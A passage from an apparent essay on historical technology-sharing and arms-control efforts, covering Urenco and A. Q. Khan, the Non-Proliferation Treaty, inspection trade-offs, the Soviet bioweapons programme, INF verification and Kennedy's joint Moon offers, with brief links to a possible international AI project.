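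Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in June 1958 and chose a national nuclear force. France tested its first bomb alone on 13 February 1960. Nuti calls the consortium "short-lived", but some of its committees outlasted the change of government. The Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) collects their progress reports from May of that year, which the archive's catalogue describes as being about "co-owned nuclear weapons". A likely explanation, offered in Moretti's *A Never-Ending Story* (2017), is that historians have paid too much attention to the atomic part of the agreement and too little to ordinary military cooperation, which lasted longer.

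The current French offer to Germany is more modest, since protecting an ally does not require teaching it to build a bomb. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bundeswehr will take part in French nuclear exercises* reports that German forces will join a French nuclear exercise for the first time, as part of a plan to extend French nuclear protection to Germany.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

The most durable joint project in nuclear technology makes reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and most power stations need a few percent. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The same machines can make uranium for bombs if they run longer.

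On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the company Urenco. The text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each country had the right to an equal share, and the supervising committee had to decide everything unanimously. No partner could sell centrifuge enrichment outside the joint enterprise. A partner with an idea for new commercial research had to offer it to the enterprise first, and could pursue it alone only if the enterprise had not accepted within four months. The partners also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons to get them. After ten years any partner could leave with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and inspection would still apply until the partners had agreed on replacements.

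Urenco is thus close to a joint project with a monopoly, though only over commercial enrichment by three allies. None of them has left. The French company Areva later joined Urenco in a venture to develop and make centrifuges (Dutch government, 2005). The three states wanted to sell fuel in competition with other suppliers, and could divide the income. Britain already had the bomb and the other two relied on American protection, so none of them needed Urenco for a weapon.

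Pakistan obtained centrifuge technology from Urenco, the joint uranium enrichment venture of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took a job at FDO, a Dutch firm that did contract work for Urenco. FDO let him work on documents classified up to secret, although all three governments should have had to approve a foreigner's access, according to *Part 1* (2021), an account based on official papers. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he was caught at Almelo reading secret papers that nobody had asked him to translate. The firm moved him to other work, and he left the country in late 1975, before a Dutch intelligence inquiry had got far.

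Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said decades later that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports the claim, but it rests mainly on Lubbers's word. If it is true, the failure resulted partly from a deliberate risk.

The official Dutch inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret information, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. In 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but a higher court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors. Later evidence against him is much stronger. In 2004 he admitted passing nuclear secrets to Iran, North Korea and Libya. That year the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors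 in Libya had seen equipment clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch and German branches. Pakistan itself tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, notes that the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had coordinated their secrecy rules on centrifuges since 1960. Khan got around these rules through a subcontractor. A state that shares a technology with two reliable governments therefore also relies on every firm they hire.

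### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology help others use it peacefully. Under this policy, called Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that countries did not use it for military purposes. The policy abandoned a central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that national governments should not run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry.

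India's nuclear test showed the weakness of relying on a promise. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had the right to send inspectors. India took plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. It called this a peaceful explosion, perhaps for digging or mining, and so claimed to have kept its promise. Canada disagreed and stopped its nuclear cooperation with India.

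Like China, India had used civilian help as the basis for a bomb. But Canada, unlike the Soviet Union, had never agreed to help with a weapon. Afterwards the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, because a buyer that one supplier refused could otherwise go to another.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned the exchange behind Atoms for Peace into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their civilian programmes. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons for now, but must negotiate towards disarmament. Most members gain access to useful technology by giving up weapons they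 may not have wanted very much, which resembles the bargain Urenco's partners made.

Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member.

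It is harder to tell how much of the restraint comes from the bargain. Italy had the scientific and industrial means to build a bomb. According to Nuti, it complained about the treaty and tried to organise other opponents before reluctantly giving in. It had hosted American nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and its close ties with the United States shaped its policy more than any offer of civilian reactors. The same is probably true of West Germany. A country with no protector and a dangerous neighbour, such as Pakistan, had much less reason to accept the bargain.

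Civilian nuclear help may make weapons more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. In his view, such a programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. They could both be right. Help makes a bomb easier to build, while inspections and dependence on foreign fuel make it riskier to attempt, though India received help without the inspections.

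### How the partnerships compare

| Partnership | Who led | How a partner could leave | What leaked or spread | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and Canada, 1943–46 | US | By consent, but Congress acted alone | Bomb design, to the Soviet Union | Britain built its own bomb |
| Soviet Union and China, 1957–60 | Soviet Union | The Soviet Union stopped deliveries and recalled its staff | Much of an industry, as intended | China built its own bomb and became a rival |
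| France, West Germany and Italy, 1957–58 | France | France chose a national force | Nothing known | France built a bomb alone |
| Urenco, since 1970 | Nobody, as shares are equal | A year's notice, after ten years | Centrifuge designs, to Pakistan and then others | The partners are still together |
| Canada and India, to 1974 | Canada | Canada stopped its help | Plutonium from a civilian reactor | India tested a device |

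In the first three cases the leader could leave without losing much, because it could finish the technology alone. A written promise did not change this, as Britain found in 1946. But leaving did not restore the leader's old advantage. People who had learned to build a reactor still knew how, and the break gave them a strong reason to become independent. The leader should therefore decide whether to trust a partner with a weapon before teaching it the basics, even though that is usually when the leader knows least about how the partner will behave.

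Equal shares and a committee that had to agree unanimously probably helped hold Urenco together, but Urenco also had an easier task because its partners could all profit from the same plants and none of them wanted to dominate the others. Giving China an equal vote in its partnership with the Soviet Union would not have made Khrushchev any less afraid of a war over Taiwan.

None of these partners were preparing to fight each other when they began working together. The cases are therefore better evidence about how allies behave than about what the United States and the Soviet Union could have built together in 1946. Allies can also become enemies, as the Soviet Union and China did. In 1969, less than nine years after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left China, the two countries' troops fought on their shared border. By then both countries had hydrogen bombs.

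## Why do mistrust and secret programmes defeat agreements?

Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also see things that would help their own government win a war. This risk can prevent an agreement that both sides would gain from, and a history of secret programmes makes each side demand even more inspection. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands could let one another into their centrifuge plants because none of them expected to fight the others.

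### How much should inspectors see?

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B. B could build a new weapon, and A worries that it will. A can respond by building weapons itself, imposing sanctions or attacking, all of which are expensive. Both would be better off with a deal in which B stays unarmed and A rewards it, perhaps with concessions in another dispute. The deal must give A a good enough chance of catching B cheating to deter B from trying (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal (the security requirement).

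Here is a simplified version of their formula for the transparency requirement. A secret attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case B gains G. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, the level of monitoring. B loses its reward, S, if A detects the attempt or if the weapon appears. B keeps the deal as long as

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.25, S = 10, G = 32 and k = 1. The right side is then 7, and τ must be at least 0.6.

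Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 6 to A, while attacking B is worth 4 + 5τ, because inspectors find more targets as the level of monitoring, τ, grows. A will then prefer to attack if τ is above 0.4, but deterring B from cheating takes a τ of at least 0.6, so no deal is possible. If inspectors could do the same job while learning half as much about targets, attacking would be worth only 4 + 2.5τ, and any level of monitoring from 0.6 to 0.8 would work.

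The transparency requirement is stricter for a technology that B could develop quickly. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.3 in the example raises the minimum level of monitoring from 0.6 to 0.8. The requirement is also stricter for a total ban than for a cap, because a few hidden warheads matter much less if the agreement allows each side a hundred. A joint project with a monopoly therefore faces the stricter requirement, since it needs a total ban on outside work.

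Mistrust alone does not prevent a deal in this model. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, B could let A watch everything, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Even an innocent state has a reason to keep inspectors out in the model. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that B stays closed even when A already knows B is arming, because B wants to protect itself in a war, not to hide the weapons.

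### Iraq's closed palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it still had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed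 were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

This is a convincing explanation of why a state with no weapons would behave as if it had them. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war of 2003 would not have happened without the trade-off. This is doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002, visited palaces and found no active weapons programme, yet the United States invaded four months later. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and a government that wants to overthrow its rival regardless has little to offer in return for openness.

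### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties therefore did not need inspectors. Air forces and armies were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription made armies easy to expand. France would not accept limits on either without inspections.

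Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had guaranteed French security in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno, and British ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the guarantee was worth. The United States worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about its defences in the Philippines. Inspectors had monitored German forces quite successfully after 1919, but Germany had lost a war and had no choice.

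The Cold War followed a similar pattern. A CIA report of 1951 observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1964 the two sides discussed a freeze on missiles but failed to agree, partly because the United States wanted inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers in SALT I without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, but Soviet missiles had also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes made it easier to check from a distance, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

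According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is a reason to take the trade-off seriously, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Governments must also want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers mostly do not. They have had no scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that looks eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

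### Which technologies can states control?

Coe and Vaynman suggest that the trade-off is worse when a weapon resembles civilian equipment, and when other secrets are close to what inspectors have to see. Later research on dual-use technology developed these two ideas by examining 24 weapon technologies. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more about other military and economic activities.

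| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Possible with spies, satellites or limited inspections: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear fuel | Agreements nearly always fail: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

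Nuclear technology is surprisingly well suited to inspection. Inspectors have to go inside the plants to rule out work on bombs, but the plants are few, expensive and isolated, and inspectors learn little there about tanks or submarines. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union. This helps explain why so many countries have accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

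A technology can also become harder to control. In 1967 states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials thought US intelligence could verify compliance. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed.

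One weakness of the table is that the researchers already knew how the negotiations had turned out when they judged whether each technology was easy or hard to distinguish. Another is that it shows how hard an agreement is to check, but not how much anyone wants one. The researchers expect AI to fall into the worst group with cyber weapons, though its chips and data centres may be easier to check than the models.

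### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the worst group. The Soviet Union secretly violated it until its own collapse. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His government judged that the weapons had little military use, especially for a country with nuclear weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and let journalists watch.

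Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the American and Soviet governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but a state that suspected a violation could do little more than complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

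The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s, but by the late 1960s it was making no progress. For decades the Soviet government had supported the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed modern genetics, which left Soviet biology far behind. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports a claim by one of the programme's scientists that military commanders had considered closing it. Instead, some time between 1969 and 1971, the government decided to expand it enormously.

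Zilinskas gives much of the credit for this to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering. He supposedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing weapons programme and needed a reason to keep it. He had influence with the military, and Ovchinnikov could offer him a new science.

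### Biopreparat

The new programme worked largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Its secret task, code-named Ferment, was to genetically engineer more effective germs for use against people. Soviet scientists tried to alter the surfaces of germs so that standard tests would miss them. They also tried to hide viruses inside bacteria, so that an antibiotic that killed the bacteria would release the virus. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a long history that Zilinskas wrote with Milton Leitenberg.

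Outsiders would have found much of this hard to recognise. A large tank for growing anthrax looks like one for growing a vaccine strain, and both defence and attack require research on dangerous germs. The Soviet government also classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the biological work was illegal, and few Soviet officials knew about it.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but they could not inspect the site, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the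 laboratory on a single day.

The strongest evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work to British intelligence. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the cover story after Britain and the United States complained. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the offensive work to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the programme was offensive.

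The convention still has no inspectors. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the convention itself, even though it had given up its own biological weapons. It argued that inspections would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence work.

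### Did Soviet leaders think the United States was cheating?

Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme probably believed that the United States still had an offensive programme. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had heard this in briefings from the KGB, the Soviet security service. When the Soviet health minister visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that his tour was superficial. *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) suggests that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because they would have done the same.

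The 1972 visit also shows why openness is less reassuring for this kind of technology. Even a thorough tour of an empty laboratory could not rule out that the work had moved to a university or a drug company, as some Soviet officials thought.

American intelligence added to the mistrust. In the late 1960s the Army and the FBI used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports of a vigorous American biological programme. One was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, the false reports continued after Nixon ended the real programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

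It is less certain how much difference the deception made. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested it may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists says more cautiously that the deception "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet officials already held. The cautious version is more likely. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 called for preparations to match the American programme, which really existed at the time. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov also wanted a large programme for their own reasons, whatever the Americans were doing.

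Senior intelligence officials probably had reports showing that the American programme had ended, though Zilinskas has to infer this because the archives are closed. They may not have passed the reports on. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek says that he believed in the American programme until he visited American sites in December 1991, and that his superiors still wanted a report saying it existed. By then, at least some of the officials in charge cared more about having a justification than about whether it was true. The disinformation was still a serious mistake, because it gave these officials evidence to use against anyone who wanted to stop.

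### Taking a joint project's findings home

A joint project creates another opportunity to cheat. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the worry that a member of an international AI project might use the project's findings to speed up a secret national programme. Fear of this could keep rivals from working together even if none of them planned to do it.

The Soviet biological programme benefited from work that other countries had published. Ovchinnikov probably learned about genetic engineering from his Western colleagues, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design in documents the United States had declassified. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs similarly damaged a project among allies.

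Diversion can let a member finish before the joint project does. Suppose a technology takes 10 units of work and the joint project does one unit a year. A member copies 80 percent of the project's findings and adds 0.3 units a year in a secret laboratory. Its programme advances by 1.1 units a year and finishes in about nine years and one month, 11 months before the joint project. Working alone, it would have taken about 33 years. If finishing first would let a state dominate the others, states have a strong reason not to join, because an honest member would be helping a rival to overtake it.

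The result changes if the joint project uses most of some scarce input, such as specialised machines. If the secret laboratory can add only 0.1 units a year, it finishes 13 months after the joint project. The project can also divide its work so that each member sees only part of it. If the member in the original example could copy only half the findings, it would finish two and a half years late. In general, a cheating member falls behind when the share it can copy and the speed of its own work add up to less than one. But members that see less of the project have less reason to take part and less assurance about what it is doing.

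A large lead therefore answers Bostrom's worry only if the joint project is ahead of its members' own secret programmes, including everything they can copy. Being years ahead of outsiders is not enough, because every member shares in that advantage. The lead also has to last long enough for the project to use it, for example to find and stop a secret programme. If the project can only finish 13 months early, a cheating member may still end up with a weapon that nobody can take away.

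The argument is weaker when finishing second does little harm, as with a technology that mainly makes electricity. It is also weaker when rivals would otherwise race openly, because they may lose little by sharing with a partner that might cheat. A joint project also makes some cheating easier to notice, because it employs many of the best people in the field and its members would notice if they left. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

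### Inspections that worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 is the best evidence that rivals can overcome the trade-off. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. From 1986 they looked for a narrower arrangement. Inspectors would watch the exit of a single missile factory on each side, and a sensor at the Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of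 the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden a few missiles, but probably not enough to matter.

Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had also come to think the military was using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect anything that mattered in a war. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and left it in 2019, but the inspections had ended in 2001.

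Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that doubt about a rival can make an agreement with inspections more likely. Inspections are most useful when a state is unsure whether its rival will comply, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign, and one that is sure its rival is honest may not need inspectors. In 1987, for example, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really wanted to limit weapons, while Soviet officials wondered what Reagan's political troubles meant for American policy.

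Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that a deal is worth 5 with an honest rival and −5 with a cheat. Inspections cost 1 and reduce the loss from a cheat to 1, because they catch it early. The average value of the deal is then:

| Chance that the rival is honest | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.4 |

If a state sees only a 10 percent chance that its rival is not hostile, it should refuse any deal. At 50 percent it should accept a deal with inspections, and at 90 percent it does better with a deal that has none. Inspections therefore become worth trying once a state that was nearly certain of its rival's hostility comes to doubt it, even if the two are not friends. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so such deals are uncommon but do happen.

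Rivals can also test a method of checking before they rely on it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough and did not ratify the treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They compared readings from distant seismometers with those from cables buried close to the bomb. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) credits such experiments with changing both sides' views of what their instruments could do. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking it.

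Egel and Vaynman also point out that past cheating did not stop these agreements. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty that limited missile defences, and it had also violated the second SALT agreement. The United States signed the INF Treaty anyway. It could accept the risk because neither violation had given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, but a secret programme to build a transformative technology might give a country one.

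### Can a gesture create trust?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that states can build trust through gestures that require a sacrifice, which an honest state would make but a dishonest one would not. Under the payoffs from the first section, each state gets 2 if both race. An honest state that persuades its rival to cooperate gets 4, so it will give up as much as 2 to persuade it. A dishonest state gets 5, because it races while its rival cooperates, so it will give up as much as 3. If a gesture requires the same sacrifice from both, a dishonest state will copy any gesture an honest one would make. A convincing gesture therefore has to reduce an honest state's payoff by less than 2 and a dishonest state's by more than 3.

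A state can reduce mistrust by giving up the means to attack, because a state that was planning to attack would be the least willing to do this. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The following year he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd thinks that gestures like these persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed. Withdrawing the tanks also made the Soviet Union less able to invade, even if Gorbachev did it to save money, as a sceptic might argue.

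Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons was a much weaker gesture. The United States thought the weapons had little use, so it was giving up little even if it kept its word, and less if it carried on in secret. Soviet officials therefore had some reason to doubt the decision, although they went much further and assumed it was a lie.

Gorbachev's record shows the limits of such trust. While his government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat was still working on biological weapons, and Soviet diplomats were still denying it. Western governments were right to believe him about the missiles and tanks, which they could count, but they learned about the biological weapons programme from a defector.

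## Why did the Moon race stay a race when later space projects were shared?

President Kennedy offered to make the Moon landing a joint expedition with the Soviet Union in 1961 and again in 1963, but nothing came of either offer. Yet the two countries docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975, and the United States and Russia have run a space station together since 1998, including during the war in Ukraine. A Moon landing had no direct military use, so it is not obvious why it was harder to share than a station.

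### The offer in Vienna

The Americans chose the Moon because they thought they could get there first. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson's reply, which The Black Vault reproduces, named a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first such project. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May.

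The same day, Kennedy told his advisers to prepare a range of offers to cooperate with the Soviet Union. Less than two weeks later, at the Vienna summit, he proposed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that they go to the Moon together. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

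His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later gave a different reason in The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019). Khrushchev feared that American engineers working beside Soviet ones would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, which might tempt the United States to strike first. The fear was reasonable, since a joint Moon project in June might have exposed the missile gap as a myth three months before American intelligence did. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control fits this case well, since the openness needed for cooperation would also have let a rival see when to attack.

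The two governments then tried to cooperate on a smaller scale. In early 1962 Khrushchev congratulated Kennedy on the first American orbital flight and wrote of pooling the two countries' efforts in space, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Imagining a World Where Soviets and Americans Joined Hands on the Moon*. That June, Hugh Dryden of NASA and the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov agreed that the two countries would exchange pictures from weather satellites, bounce radio signals off an American balloon satellite, and measure the Earth's magnetic field.

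In all of these, each side kept its own equipment and mostly exchanged results. Even so, Dryden's August 1963 letter about the next steps went unanswered until December.

### The United Nations speech

Kennedy made his second offer in public, at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. He asked why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and suggested a joint expedition. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and in August they had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The historian John Logsdon thinks Kennedy wanted a joint landing to be the next step after that treaty.

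The proposal was less carefully planned. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* quotes the memoirs of Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger, who put the idea into an early draft because he wanted something dramatic and thought "what the hell". He had forgotten that Kennedy had already suggested it in Vienna.

Members of Congress who had voted for Apollo, the American Moon programme, to beat the Russians were bewildered. On 10 October the House of Representatives cut NASA's budget request by $612 million, to $5.1 billion. It also voted to forbid spending the money on a Moon landing with communist countries, as the Chicago Tribune (1963) reported the next day. The final law went further and required the consent of Congress for a joint landing with "any other country". Johnson, who was president by the time it reached him, objected in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the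 Independent Offices Appropriation Act* (1963) that the clause was undesirable in principle. He added that it would have no practical effect, because there was no chance of a joint landing before the funding year ended the following June.

Kennedy had told Congress that the offer did not change Apollo's priority. But on 12 November he directed NASA to work out proposals for real cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings. He was assassinated ten days later, and NASA delivered its report to Johnson on 31 January 1964.

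### What NASA thought of a joint landing

NASA advised against any project that would make the United States depend on the Soviet Union. If Soviet engineers were responsible for an essential part of Apollo, their government could hold up the American programme while secretly continuing with its own. NASA had also placed nearly all the main Apollo contracts by then, so a new design would have been very expensive.

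Thomas Turner, an engineer at an American aircraft company, proposed that the United States launch only a small lunar lander into Earth orbit, where it would meet a large Soviet spacecraft. The Soviet craft would carry the lander to the Moon, and one American and one Soviet would descend to the surface in the lander. Neither country would then need to develop everything required for a landing. NASA considered the plan in some detail but disliked this division of work, which it called an "unacceptable interdependence." It also pointed out that the United States wanted a large rocket anyway.

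Even exchanging information about the Moon was awkward. If one country was well ahead, it would have little to learn from the other. If they were close, facts about the lunar surface or a good landing site could decide the race, so each would want to keep them secret. NASA recommended starting with results from past flights, which the United States could partly check from other sources. The two sides would then describe their plans, and only then look for joint projects. The most realistic projects were unmanned, such as measuring radiation on the way to the Moon.

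NASA also thought it could gain from exchanging astronauts, because an American training in the Soviet Union would see much that was otherwise secret. This was presumably a reason for the Soviet Union to refuse.

### Was Khrushchev about to accept?

The first Soviet reaction to Kennedy's speech was friendly. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told reporters it was "very good" (Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*). But on 26 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success.

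Sergei Khrushchev claimed that his father changed his mind soon afterwards. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reported his account that Nikita Khrushchev decided in early November that the Americans would learn about Soviet rockets anyway, and that the Soviet Union might as well get some American technology in return. In the 2019 interview, Sergei said that the Soviet Union now had enough missiles to destroy the United States and no longer had a weakness to hide. He also said that a joint project would have saved money. These reasons are compatible, and the larger missile force is a good explanation of why Nikita Khrushchev might have accepted in 1963 what he had refused in 1961.

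The evidence is thin, though. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, told The Space Review that most of what is known about the Soviet response comes from Sergei, who recalled private conversations decades later. The Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces firmly opposed cooperation. Seattle Astronomy (2015) reports Logsdon as saying that Khrushchev was interested but that his advisers talked him out of it because working together would reveal that the Soviet Union could not yet launch a Moon landing.

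Khrushchev was probably more open to the idea than he had been in Vienna, but even if he had agreed to talk, the two countries would still have been far from agreeing on a landing. In early September Blagonravov had suggested discussing a joint landing only after both countries had put instruments on the Moon, which did not happen until 1966. Kennedy would also have needed the consent of a Congress that had just voted against the idea. Even if Kennedy had lived, a joint weather satellite or a shared survey of landing sites was more likely than a joint landing.

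### Prestige, rockets and secrecy

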